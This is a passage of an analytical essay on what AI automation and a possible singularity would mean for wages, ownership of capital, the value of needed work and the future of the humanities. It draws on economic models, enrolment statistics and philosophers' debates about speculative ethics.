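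Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, a worker's wage depends on the value of the computing that the worker saves. Suppose the computing needed to do an hour of an accountant's work could instead produce 30 dollars' worth of goods. No employer would pay the accountant more than 30 dollars an hour, since a machine would be cheaper. But competing employers would pay up to 30, because hiring the accountant frees the computing for other uses. People who do supplementary work that nobody bothers to automate earn less than the cost of automating it.

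Better software therefore doesn't necessarily lower wages. If software halves the computing needed for every task, each unit of computing produces twice as much, and the accountant still earns 30 dollars. But if it halves the computing needed for accounting alone, the accountant's wage falls by nearly half.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero with or without a singularity, because computing grows faster than the number of people. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. At that rate, eight billion brains would still far outperform the computers. If replicating a person takes as much computing as a brain does, the world's computing has to double about 23 times before labour's share falls to 1 percent. That takes 46 years if computing doubles every two years, but less than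 12 if it doubles every six months.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so their work in the AGI economy must be worth at least as much. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two comparisons start from different places. Restrepo's workers have no machines before AGI, whereas Korinek and Suh's already have plenty. In the first table above, the wage of 1 after full automation is what a worker with no machines earns, so it is a loss only to someone who was earning 4.3 by using other people's capital. Most workers in rich countries do use other people's capital. To live as before, people in the zone would need factories, farmland and power stations, all of which have owners. Restrepo accepts that if such resources are scarce,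 his argument shows only that the combined income from labour and those resources won't fall.

### Income from ownership

When wages are a small part of income, how well people live depends mainly on what they own. Suppose the fully automated economy from the table has ten workers and 90 units of capital. It produces 100, of which 10 goes to wages and 90 to the owners of capital. If the workers own the capital equally, each receives 10, more than twice the highest wage in the table. If one worker owns all of it, that worker receives 91 and the other nine receive 1 each.

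A tax could close much of the gap. To give the nine the 4.3 they earned when wages were highest, a government would have to take about 37 percent of the income from capital and share it equally among all ten. This ignores any effect of the tax on saving. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns widely.

Such a scheme looks easier economically than politically. Today, people who depend on wages have some power because the economy depends on their work. A strike can stop trains or close hospitals, and governments need skilled workers who pay tax. After full automation, a strike would stop very little. People could still vote, which could be enough in a well-established democracy, but not everyone lives in one. A country whose citizens own few of the world's computers would also have little to tax. These are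 reasons to settle the ownership question while human work is still valuable.

Owning computing power matters most at the beginning. Korinek and Suh find that when machines suddenly become able to do many new tasks, the scarce chips for those tasks earn very high returns. After enough investment, the chips earn no more than other capital, though early investors would keep the fortunes they had made.

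### What could keep people in demand

Some customers may prefer a person, however good the machine is. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society decides to reserve for people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. But they also say such jobs could disappear. For example, if AI became clearly fairer than human judges, it would be hard to justify letting humans decide whether people keep their freedom.

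Restrepo is more sceptical about the human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. He may well be right about therapy, because the patient's goal is to get better. His argument is less convincing for a wedding, a football match or a friend's advice, where the person is part of what people want. Computing cannot supply that, so his assumption that it can replicate all work would be false there. Wages in these jobs could then rise with everyone's income, provided that people spent a steady share of their income on such work. Nobody knows how large that share would be.

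The remaining demand might also go to very few people. In another version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in the hardest task they can do. A shrinking group at the top earns ever more, while everyone else's wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

Governments could protect wages by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh simulate this for the scenario with full automation after 20 years, with limits on automation starting around year 14. Wages then grow steadily instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost everything it could have produced. By then, taxing the larger output and sharing the proceeds would make workers much richer than protecting their wages, if they could trust a government to do it.

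### Conclusions that need a singularity

The models suggest different answers for different claims about work:

| Claim about work | Plateau | Gradual automation | Economy-wide singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets harder to start in some exposed careers | Likely | Likely | Very likely |
| Most people's wages fall sharply | Unlikely | Likely only if automation outpaces capital | Quite possible, unless faster technical progress raises them |
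| Labour's share of income falls towards zero | No | Yes, over decades, if automation becomes nearly complete | Yes, possibly within years |
| Whole occupations shrink faster than their members retire | Rarely | Sometimes | Commonly |

A singularity makes the clearest difference in the last row. Suppose that careers last 40 years and an occupation's members are evenly spread in age. If the occupation stops hiring, it shrinks by half in 20 years without dismissing anybody. Young people are the ones affected, because they have to start elsewhere, and the American payroll data show a similar pattern. If the occupation has to shrink by half in three years, retirement removes only 7.5 percent of its members, so employers have to dismiss another 42.5 percent. Many of these would be older people, who already take longer to find new work.

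Even a sudden leap in AI software might not replace people suddenly. Restrepo describes two kinds of transition. If computing is scarce, companies automate a task only when they have computing power to spare, and total wages rise smoothly. If computing is plentiful but the software for a task is not yet good enough, wages can drop suddenly when better software arrives. A software intelligence explosion might lead to either, depending on whether it also made AI cheap to run. If each artificial worker still needed many chips, the speed of replacement would depend on how fast factories could make them.

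An intelligence explosion could stay inside AI research for some time, so anyone who predicts mass unemployment within a few years must assume either that the explosion spreads across the economy in that time or that jobs are automated very rapidly without one. Neither assumption is needed to predict that owners will eventually receive most of the world's income.

### Whether life would be worse without needed work

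Restrepo ends his paper by observing that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". Even if the ownership problem were solved and everyone were comfortable, people might still have lost something that nothing else could replace. The philosopher Harvey Lederman raises this possibility in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, where he describes a *post-instrumental world* in which machines meet everyone's important needs and human effort is no longer necessary to meet them.

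Lederman once thought it would be an irreparable loss if machines made all the discoveries in science and mathematics. Only one explorer could be first to the South Pole, and people could no longer devote their lives to making discoveries if machines made them all. He changed his mind because of an example. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life any worse, because he still saved all those people. On this view, a discovery is valuable for the joy, understanding or help it brings, and being first doesn't add to its value.

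The example separates being first from being useful, but Fleming remains useful in it only because the aliens kept penicillin to themselves. A scientist in a post-instrumental world would be neither first nor useful, so the loss of discovery would be part of a larger loss, the loss of the chance to help people who need it.

Lederman takes that loss more seriously. He thinks service to others is good in itself, and that everyone should agree its end would be a loss. But he denies that the loss would outweigh the gains. He argues that much work is miserable, citing Luo Huazhang, a Chinese factory worker who quit, cycled to Tibet and started a movement for "lying flat". He also thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease and poverty because it deprives us of the chance to be heroes.

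This last reply seems right about what we should wish for, but it doesn't show that our own lives would be as good. A firefighter can be glad that there are no more fires and still have less to live for. A better reason for optimism is that people can be useful even when they are replaceable. Another nurse could do almost any nurse's job today, but the patient still gets better because of the nurse who treats them.

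The philosopher John Danaher goes further than Lederman. In *Automation and Utopia*, he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hasten the end of the need to work. But his evidence about bad jobs also supports improving jobs and shortening hours. It supports ending the need to work altogether only if people would have enough worth doing afterwards.

Lederman and Danaher both find an answer in the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined games as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Lederman prefers to call them *artificial projects*, because they include running a marathon, learning a piano piece and skiing to the Pole as well as chess. People already find purpose in projects that meet no need. Chess has never been more popular, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Lederman adds love, friendship, travel, art made by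 machines, understanding for its own sake and shaping one's own character.

In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that we watch high-jumpers to see a human jump, but value a painting or a theory for the result. Lederman replied that people could learn to value the human effort in those too. That is possible, but it would greatly change what art and science are for. The same reader doubted that hobbies would be enough for most people. Lederman suspects that academics would struggle more than most, because they love their jobs.

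Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, as Lederman describes it, applies the idea of a solved world to the family. Bostrom suggests that if a robot were more patient than any parent and better at teaching a child to read, a loving parent might have to step aside. Lederman isn't sure. He thinks that helping each other with small things could be worth more than doing them perfectly. As with the therapist, the answer depends on whether what matters is the service or the person who gives it. If children want their own parents, those parents are still needed to raise them, however good robots become, and the world isn't fully post-instrumental.

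Lederman is still left with grief. He compares the loss to the slow death of the dialects in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where a single village may have its own word for chestnut porridge. The young people who leave have better lives, and hardly anyone wants to go back to the time when it was hard to be sure of a meal, but the loss is still worth grieving. Lederman trained to produce knowledge, in a culture that made work central to who people are, and he doubts that he could adapt. He also fears that superintelligent machines would pursue projects he couldn't understand well enough to feel part of.

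He says the core of his dread doesn't depend on whether human redundancy comes in two years, twenty or two hundred. He is right about the value of a post-instrumental world, which would be equally good or bad whenever it arrived. A low probability of a singularity therefore doesn't answer his question about value, but a reason to think machines will never do all needed work would. His grief, however, does depend on timing. He expects people who grow up in the new world to know how to live in it, and the loss to fall on those who built their lives around work. If the change took two hundred years, nobody would have to abandon a life built around work midway through it.

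## What follows for the humanities, with and without a singularity

Lederman built his life around producing knowledge. Such a life was already getting harder to start in the humanities (history, literature, languages, philosophy, religion and art) before AI could write a passable essay. Whether a singularity would end it depends on what the humanities are for, and their defenders have proposed at least four purposes.

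Some say the humanities teach skills employers pay for, such as close reading and clear writing. Others point to the knowledge they produce about the human past and its works. Studying them may also make a person more thoughtful or more free, and some hope it improves our judgement about what is worth wanting. An argument that works in one future can fail in another, and a good reason to study a subject may not be a reason to pay anyone to teach it.

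| What the humanities provide | Plateau | Gradual automation | Economy-wide singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that employers pay for | Survives, and may gain | Survives while AI's judgement lags | Fails, except where customers want a person |
| Knowledge of the past and its works | Survives, with less routine scholarship | Still worth having, but fewer people find it | Still worth having, but machines find nearly all of it |
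| Formation of the person | Survives if students still do the work | The same | The same, and becomes the main reason to study |
| Judgement about what is worth wanting | Survives | Survives | Survives if people keep control of AI |

### A decline that began before AI

American colleges awarded 164,847 bachelor's degrees in the humanities in 2025, the fewest since 1991 and 30.4 percent below the 2012 peak. *Fewer and Fewer Students Earn Degrees in the Humanities*, in Daily Nous, reproduces these figures from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The humanities' share of all degrees fell from nearly 15 percent to 8.1 percent in twenty years.

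Very little of this can be due to AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when most students who would graduate the following spring had already chosen their subjects. Calculated from the Academy's percentages, the drop in the yearly number of degrees had reached about 68,000 by 2023, which is 94 percent of the total drop from 2012 to 2025. Since then the decline has almost stopped, at 2.1 percent in 2024 and 0.4 percent in 2025.

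Degrees reflect choices that students made years earlier, so enrolment is a better guide to the present. Townsend, in *Enrollment Data Signal More Humanities Degree Declines Ahead*, counts 556,369 humanities majors in autumn 2015 and 398,589 in autumn 2025. The number fell by just under 2 percent a year before the pandemic, by 6.2 percent in 2020, and by an average of 3.8 percent a year after that. If the fall after 2020 was steady, about 70 percent of the loss had happened by autumn 2022. AI can't have started the faster decline, though it may have helped to prolong it. Townsend suggests other causes, including worries about employment and declining interest in teaching. Heads of department surveyed for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Academic Humanities Today* name fear of poor job prospects as by far the main reason students avoid these majors. News about AI could easily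 add to that fear.

Such declines can reverse. The number of degrees awarded each year in English, history, languages and philosophy fell by more than half between 1971 and 1984, then recovered to 88 percent of its peak by 2009, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bachelor's Degrees in the Humanities*. Philosophy enrolments rose in 2024 and 2025 and are back at their 2015 level. But if the overall number of humanities majors kept falling by 3.8 percent a year, it would drop another 62 percent by 2050, even without a singularity.

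The number of history faculty also fell by 16 percent between 2015 and 2024, according to federal estimates cited by the American Historical Association (2026). Of the 1,799 people who earned history doctorates in 2019 and 2020, the association could confirm only 175 in full-time faculty posts in the field, according to History News Network. That is a lower bound, but even a much higher figure would leave most of them without such a post.

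Recent closures have had stated causes other than AI. Because of a $45 million budget shortfall, the University of North Texas plans to cut or merge more than 70 programmes, and its linguistics degrees are among those ending. Higher Ed Dive's *University of North Texas to cut or merge over 70 academic programs* reports that the university lost more international graduate students than it had expected. The University of Houston removed about 100 courses from its core curriculum to comply with a state law (Unglesbee, 2026, *University of Houston slashes 40% of courses from its core curriculum*). *UT Austin Axes Several Ethnic, Gender Studies Majors* (Whitford, 2026) describes the end of four majors at the University of Texas at Austin, which some faculty members see as part of a campaign against those fields. The University of Iowa closed an African American studies major that had nine students.

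AI's influence is more visible in the programs colleges open. The Savannah College of Art and Design stopped admitting sculpture students this year because of weak job prospects, a year after it launched a major in applied AI. American colleges now offer about 80 AI majors (Wong and Mulvey, 2026, *New career paths*).

### Skills, and the gap that demand depends on

Some people who sell AI say the humanities are about to recover. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic who studied literature, told ABC News that studying them would be "more important than ever". She said AI models are already very good at science and engineering, while understanding ourselves and our history will always matter. Dowd's *What AI Kant do* collects similar remarks from other executives. Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, thinks AI is better at rational thinking than at emotional depth, and would concentrate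 on teaching a three-year-old emotional skills. The investor Mark Cuban, who predicted a decade ago that English majors would have an edge, calls curiosity the greatest skill a person can have alongside AI.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast because it needs customers and voters to believe that its products will leave them something valuable to do, and Hastings joined its board in 2025. Leon Wieseltier, who edits the journal Liberties, told Dowd that technology leaders know American society is going to turn against them. None of this makes the forecast false, but hiring data would be better evidence than interviews. Amodei says that Anthropic looks for people who are compassionate and curious about others, but many physicists also have those traits.

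In *The Honest Case for the Humanities*, the philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument, based on particular skills such as reading difficult texts closely, writing precisely and noticing where a confident-sounding paragraph doesn't answer the question. AI produces fluent text in enormous quantities, so people who can tell which of it is right are scarce. Pinillos therefore calls human judgement the bottleneck on the whole technology.

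He also has evidence that these skills can be taught. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez studied more than half a million American undergraduates and found that strong readers tend to choose philosophy. After allowing for that, philosophy majors still did better than any other major on the verbal part of the standard graduate-school test and on the law-school admission test, where their advantage was 2 points on a scale from 120 to 180. So philosophy probably does teach something, though other differences between the students could explain part of the result, and the study doesn't show that employers pay for what philosophy teaches.

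The gap in judgement exists now, as METR found when it asked AI models to design evaluations, but a forecast of rising demand depends on the gap lasting.

The earlier ten-task economy, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, shows how much a lasting gap can raise the wage of the person who fills it. Suppose each task has one worker, who is paid their marginal product, the rate at which more of their work would add to output. At the start, everyone earns 0.1. AI then makes nine tasks a thousand times more productive, and the person who does the tenth earns 9.8, almost a hundred times as much as before. If AI then does a thousand times as much of the tenth task too, that person's wage falls back to 0.1, although the economy produces a thousand times as much as it did at the start. In this example, demand for the last human skill is highest just before machines acquire it. A student who chooses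 a degree because graduates are in demand may therefore be seeing that demand at its peak.

Empathy looks less likely than judgement to remain a gap in what AI can do, because AI may already be good enough at it for many purposes. In *Will the Humanities Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, a New Yorker essay, the Princeton historian of science D. Graham Burnett (2025) describes asking his students to discuss the history of attention with a chatbot. One told him that she didn't think anyone had ever paid such pure attention to her and her thinking. She had also felt free, because the machine wasn't a person and she owed it nothing. But at an event described in the NUS Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences' *In the age of AI, the humanities and social sciences* (2026), the psychologist Yow Wei Quin said that while some older adults in her studies found conversational AI comforting, others found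 it unsettling or risky.

As with the AI therapist, a machine may satisfy people who want a patient listener, but not those who want a person to care about them. A singularity would give machines the abilities they lack, but it would not change that preference. But nothing suggests that most of the jobs that depend on the preference would require a humanities degree.

Gradual automation would close the gap at different times in different kinds of work. Rousse and Scapini observe in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI now lets novices produce expert-level output. Experts might earn more by checking that output, or employers might stop seeing why they need experts. Experts could also become scarcer, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it, and employers are already hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI.

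If AI plateaued, it would keep making mistakes that sound right, and people would have to catch them. The executives' forecast is therefore most plausible if their own products stop improving much. That assumption is hard for Anthropic to rely on, because its own index shows Claude taking over a growing share of the company's research.

### Scholarship when a machine can write the book

Burnett thinks AI has already ended one kind of scholarship. He gave NotebookLM, a free Google tool, a 900-page packet of readings from his course on attention and asked it for a podcast. Five minutes later he had a 32-minute conversation between two synthetic voices. He thought it deserved an A-minus, but raised the grade to an A when the voices connected Kant's theory of the sublime with a Volvo advertisement. He also predicts that within five years it will make little sense for historians to keep writing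 traditional monographs, specialist books on a single subject, because nobody will read them and AI will be able to generate them endlessly.

He made this prediction in April 2025 about systems like the ones he was using, and he considers debates about AGI largely semantic. The prediction could therefore come true even if AI progress plateaus, so its coming true wouldn't be evidence of a singularity.

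His experiment supports the prediction less than it seems to. Burnett spent a decade on the research behind that packet, which includes untranslated German works on aesthetics and extracts from nineteenth-century laboratory manuals. Choosing what belongs in a packet is a different task from discussing it. Many monographs also report on documents that no other living person has read, and a language model can't generate the contents of a letter it has never seen. He may still be right about the readers, since most monographs have always had few.

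In *AI and the future of the humanities*, the critic Henry Oliver (2026) describes using AI on a narrower question. He had read that the phrase "self-command" was not widely used in eighteenth-century moral writing outside the work of Adam Smith, and he doubted it. Checking the original texts would have been a large job, so he spent about 45 minutes questioning Claude and GPT-6 Astra instead. He came away somewhat depressed because it seemed inevitable that language models would dominate this kind of work.

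People usually defend human scholarship by saying that we want to know what people think, not what machines think. Oliver finds this defense inadequate for a subject like the history of a phrase, because he also wants to know the truth about it. If people have to choose between knowing less from human work and knowing more from AI, he asks, "for how long will we be able to choose not knowing?"

He doesn't give the answer he got or say whether he checked it, so his essay is better evidence of convenience than of accuracy. But the argument doesn't depend on how accurate the models are today, and it gets stronger as they improve. It applies best to questions with a definite answer, such as how many writers used "self-command", which is nearly a matter of counting. It applies less well to whether Smith and Jane Austen meant the same thing by the term, because two people who know all the facts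 could still disagree about the interpretation.

Oliver expects something like this division. He thinks there will be less scholarship in the long run and more criticism, because finding out what someone said will rarely be worth doing unless it contributes to a larger judgement. He also expects people to keep a bigger role in the humanities than in mathematics. This could raise the status of people who work in the humanities, though perhaps not of those who do so now.

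One way to protect scholars would be to keep archives out of AI training data. Oliver dislikes the idea and asks why an ambitious teenager in Newcastle shouldn't be able to read Nelson's papers online. The British Library hasn't digitised some of its major collections, largely because of the expense, and he would like the new AI philanthropists to pay for the work. Digitisation would make the past much better known, so anyone who defends the humanities for the knowledge they produce has to welcome it, even though it would also remove one of the remaining reasons to employ a historian.

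Readers have more reason to want a human author when the question isn't one of fact. A reader of a war memoir wants to hear from someone who was there, which an invented memoir can't offer, however vivid. Some readers also follow a particular historian for that person's judgement, as others follow a novelist. This interest could survive a singularity, but living authors would have to share it with dead ones, who have already written far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. People might therefore continue to write for human readers, but few would have paid work as writers.

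### Understanding that nobody can hand over

Burnett doesn't mourn the monograph much, because he thinks the humanities were always really for the people who study them. Research can't settle how to live or how to face death. He calls those questions "the work of being, not knowing", and thinks university humanists have neglected them for about seventy years while imitating the sciences.

At the Singapore event, the philosopher Qu Hsueh Ming gave a more practical version of this argument. He said that writing is a way of organising and systematising one's ideas, so nobody can leave it to a language model and get the same benefit. This would still be true after a singularity, because a better model would improve the text without giving its user the benefit of writing it.

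One of Burnett's students said he felt crushed, because he couldn't see what to do with his life if machines could do everything faster. Another replied with Kant's account of the sublime, in which something vast first dwarfs us and then we realise that our minds can grasp it. She said AI was a tsunami, but it couldn't touch what it was to be her. Burnett thinks she gave the right answer. Her point about what it is to be her would hold against any machine, but the comparison with Kant might not, because our minds could be unable to grasp a superintelligence.

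Burnett also separates being from knowing too sharply. People work out how to live partly by learning how others lived, and somebody had to establish those facts. The critic Louis Menand gave nearly the opposite advice in 2021, also in The New Yorker. He said humanists should be defending "their role in the knowledge business" rather than standing aloof in the name of higher things (quoted in Athenaeum Review, *The Future of the Humanities*). That advice was sensible then and would remain so if AI progress plateaus. After a singularity, humanists might have no such role left to defend, and Burnett's position would be stronger than Menand's.

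Personal formation has a poor record as a public argument for the humanities. Pinillos believes in their intrinsic value but points out that appeals to it persuade only people who already see it, as praise for a beautiful endgame persuades only people who like chess. He also objects to the claim that only humane learning makes us free, which would mean that most people who have ever lived were unfree. His grandfather in rural Peru left school as a child, and Pinillos doesn't think he was unfree.

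McMaster University's *Why should humanities education persist in an AI age?* makes the weaker claim that people should have the chance to develop their capacities, which doesn't imply that anyone who didn't study is a slave to desire. The paper defends the German idea of *Bildung*, or self-development, with examples that include the American educator Anna Julia Cooper, who saw higher education for Black women as a key step towards social change. This claim is easier to defend to a legislature, but it doesn't show that a university has to provide the chance or that the subject has to be history.

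A singularity might make the argument easier to win. If machines met everyone's needs and governments shared the proceeds, nobody would need a degree to get a job, and studying Greek would take no money from hospitals. But students might learn from an AI tutor, so formation could survive without the teaching profession. Students would still need professors if they also wanted an older person who had worked on the same questions and cared how students answered them.

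The immediate danger comes from much weaker systems. Burnett says that teachers can no longer make students read or write, and can only set work that students want to do. That went well in his own class, but his students had chosen a notoriously hard course at Princeton, and he offers no evidence from students who need a pass to graduate. A chatbot that writes a decent essay is enough to let those students skip the effort that was supposed to form them.

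### Taste, privilege and the power to decide

The philosopher Eric Schliesser opens *This is not another Substack Post on AGI and The Humanities* by quoting a triumphant paragraph from Pinillos about soaring demand for human judgement. Schliesser agrees with the general argument and adds that widespread use of AI will make genuine expertise more valuable. This seems likely as long as AI has weaknesses that only an expert can spot. After a singularity, it would be true only where people insisted on a human expert.

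Most of the post is about how the most famous universities distribute privilege, which Schliesser thinks discussions of the humanities tactfully ignore. These universities put students into the networks that lead to status, jobs and wealth. The humanities there helped students gain opportunities but never prepared them for a particular entry-level job. At their best, they also gave a future elite some taste, learning and judgement. Schliesser values this because elites without taste are boring and make shared spaces uglier.

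This role depends less than the others on what AI can do. If most income went to the owners of capital, as in the models of full automation, knowing those owners might be worth more than any skill. Schliesser fears that universities could keep producing privilege without the humanities. He says the people who gained most from these networks, in Silicon Valley and on Wall Street, now hold them in contempt, though he concedes his evidence is indirect. In his view, universities that won't defend the humanities invite attacks on their own status and would deserve to lose it.

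A singularity could also leave decisions to fewer people, which would make it more important that those people had thought about what is worth wanting. A literature degree may not ensure this, since many well-read people have governed badly.

A superintelligent adviser might understand human happiness better than any philosopher, but that wouldn't mean it should decide for people. A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it, because it is the patient's body. Greater intelligence also can't settle some questions, because they have no answer to find. If half a town wants to keep its old theatre and half wants housing on the site, a machine can predict how everyone will feel about each choice, but the residents still have to decide whose wishes should give way.

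AI can hide such choices by making them look technical. At the Singapore event, the geographer Mark Graham said that AI systems look objective but show systematic bias when researchers examine them at scale, and that making them objective is impossible. Lionel Wee, the faculty's dean, traced part of the problem to the historical record, which reflects old decisions about whose voices counted. A better model might list the missing voices more completely than any historian could, but people would still have to argue about how much weight to give them now.

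People can decide such things only if they control the machines and have time to argue. If years of change happened in months, the companies or governments that ran the systems might settle most questions before anyone else had discussed them. And if the machines weren't as docile as Good required, even people's wisest judgements about what was worth wanting wouldn't affect what happened.

Even people in control might find that their old ideals no longer fitted the world. An essay in The Point draws on the philosopher Jonathan Lear's book about Plenty Coups, a Crow leader, to discuss AI. Plenty Coups said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". Lear took this to show that people can live to see their own values become unintelligible, which is worse than seeing others reject them. A historian's pride in patient archival work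 might not make sense to someone born after a singularity. But historians have studied such losses, and their knowledge might help people living through one.

### A historian decides whether to write a monograph

Suppose that in 2027 a historian is considering a monograph on a dockworkers' mutual-aid club in Hull, whose letters nobody has digitised. The historian expects to spend two years in the archive and four more reading, writing and revising, so the book would come out in 2033.

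If the aim is to get a permanent post, the odds are poor in all three futures. They were already poor for people who finished their doctorates in 2019, before AI could have been a cause. A historian who already has a post may need the book for promotion. But once AI can write a competent monograph, a committee can learn much less about an author from a finished manuscript, so a sensible one would also question the historian in person.

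If AI plateaus, the project makes sense with some changes. AI could find related scholarship, check the draft for errors and, once somebody had photographed the handwritten letters, transcribe them. This might save two years. Burnett's five years run out in April 2030, before the book would appear even with that help, so the historian should think hard about who will read it. A long survey of earlier work on mutual-aid clubs would be wasted effort, because any reader could get one by asking an AI. The new letters, with an argument about why they matter, would still be worth publishing.

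Under gradual automation, someone might digitise the whole archive in the fourth year. Anyone could then ask for a history of the club and get a decent one that afternoon. The historian can prepare for this by publishing the photographs and transcriptions first, then articles, and the book last. The transcriptions would be useful for any later account, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The book would need to offer something readers wanted from this historian in particular, such as a view about what the dockers owed one another.

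Now suppose that a singularity-type event begins in 2029, just as the historian's two years in the archive end, and spreads beyond AI research. Any letters the historian hasn't photographed are still in boxes in Hull, and a superintelligence couldn't read them until someone scanned them. After that, it could write a better book than the historian could. The historian would still understand the dockers in a way that no machine's book could replace, and some of the dockers' grandchildren might prefer an account by a person who had spent two years with the letters. Whether that justifies four more years of work depends on why the historian started. A historian who wanted to understand these people could carry on, because being first was never what made the work worthwhile, which is also what Lederman came to think about discovery. A historian who mainly wanted the world to know about them would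 do better to stop writing and help scan the remaining letters.

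## Whether conclusions drawn from an uncertain "if" can be trusted

A historian who gave up a book in 2027 because a singularity might begin in 2029, or a university that closed its history department for the same reason, would be relying on a conditional statement. The "if" part of such a statement is the *antecedent* and the "then" part is the *consequent*. The whole statement can be true even if the antecedent never comes about. "If a singularity happens, few people will earn a living from scholarship" may well be true, but it gives nobody a reason to act until they have some idea how probable a singularity is.

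### How the "if" disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues in *If and Then* (2007) that people who discuss future technology often lose track of the "if". He was writing about the ethics of human enhancement and of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). In the arguments he criticises, a writer starts from something merely possible and concludes that its consequences need attention now, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present". Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

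His clearest example is research on ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality soon is complicit in murder. This treats a factual doubt about the "if" as a moral offence, which makes it hard to ask whether the research is likely to work.

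Trend lines can have a similar effect. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, or about five letters a minute. According to the minutes, a "similar rate of progress" might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thinks this forecast implicitly relied on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and the arithmetic supports him. If the devices had kept improving twentyfold every four years, they would have matched speech by about 2013. The 2020 date implies a doubling roughly every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law. The forecast was too early but not absurd. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported an implant that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in conversation.

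Nordmann also objects to a 2006 passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as treating the two outcomes as equally probable because neither is certain. That is a little harsh, since Bostrom asked only that people take the possibility seriously. But an outcome that nobody has ruled out could have a probability of 0.5 or 0.0001, so we can't decide how much to prepare from that alone.

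Nordmann contrasts these arguments with a conditional claim about global warming, that if current trends continue, the sea will cover the Netherlands within a few decades. People responded by asking whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. Those questions are about present conditions, which determine whether the antecedent will come true. The Dutch also plan for higher seas, so people can check an antecedent and prepare for its consequent at the same time, but the preparation should reflect what they find.

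### Whether concern is too scarce to spend

Even someone who always remembers that a conclusion depends on an uncertain "if" might be wasting time on it. Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on incredible futures. While ethicists were discussing machines that might read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which can relieve tremors and depression as soon as it is switched on but can also alter a patient's mood.

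Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, add that speculative technologies take ethicists' attention away from more likely ones. Mind-reading devices would require rapid progress in linguistics and cognitive psychology as well as in sensors, and those fields tend to move slowly. Meanwhile, remote monitoring of patients was likely to change how they dealt with doctors and hospitals, and hardly any ethicist was studying it. Nordmann and Rip also noticed that ethical debate makes a technology look powerful, so its most visionary promoters are the first to call for such debate.

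Some early work on uncertain futures has been useful, though. *Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, describes a 1999 lecture in which the geneticist Francis Collins imagined a 23-year-old patient in 2010 taking genetic tests and getting drugs to match. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010. But the Human Genome Project had spent 5 percent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues, who mostly side with Nordmann, think this helped people write guidelines and laws in advance. Presumably the work was useful despite the bad forecast because employers and insurers could misuse genetic information even if it did little for patients.

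The same consideration can help a university decide what to study. A committee that spends a year planning for superintelligence isn't spending that year on falling enrolment. But working out how to examine students who can get an essay from a chatbot will be useful even if AI never improves again.

### Futures that we may be unable to judge

Nordmann's third objection would hold even if concern were unlimited. He argues that we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so we have no standpoint from which to say that a transformed humanity would be better. For example, we cannot say whether the world would improve if many more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, or whether they would start fighting. Instead, he says, people treat a human being as a machine with adjustable features and ask for more of each, so that smart becomes smarter and happy becomes happier.

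This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know that life as a merged human and machine would be wonderful. It is much weaker against most conclusions about work, such as "People who lose their wages will need another income," because they are about people like us in changed circumstances. Lederman's post-instrumental world also contains ordinary human beings, so he can ask whether they would miss being needed.

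Nordmann accepts improbable scenarios as thought experiments, as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts. He asks whether you would choose to be more or less as you are if you could choose your body and mind. The answer reveals something about what we value now, even if nobody ever has that choice. Lederman's story about aliens who discovered penicillin first is the same kind of thought experiment.

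### Roache's case for unlikely futures

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues set out her argument, some speculative futures contain great harms or great goods, and we ought to avoid the harms and pursue the goods. Telling them apart takes ethical judgement, so we ought to give ethical consideration to future possibilities. Otherwise, ethicists would get involved only after scientists had chosen a direction. Roache considers the issue of speculation a distraction, because what matters is how much value is at stake. If an outcome is severe enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours preparing for it even when it is very unlikely.

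Her examples vary in strength. She mentions the lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case it created a black hole that destroyed the Earth. King and colleagues answer that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, not that they were right to. She also describes bacteria that resist every antibiotic as a future problem worth preparing for. King and colleagues reply that resistant bacteria were already killing patients, so a focus on present problems would have led to the same research.

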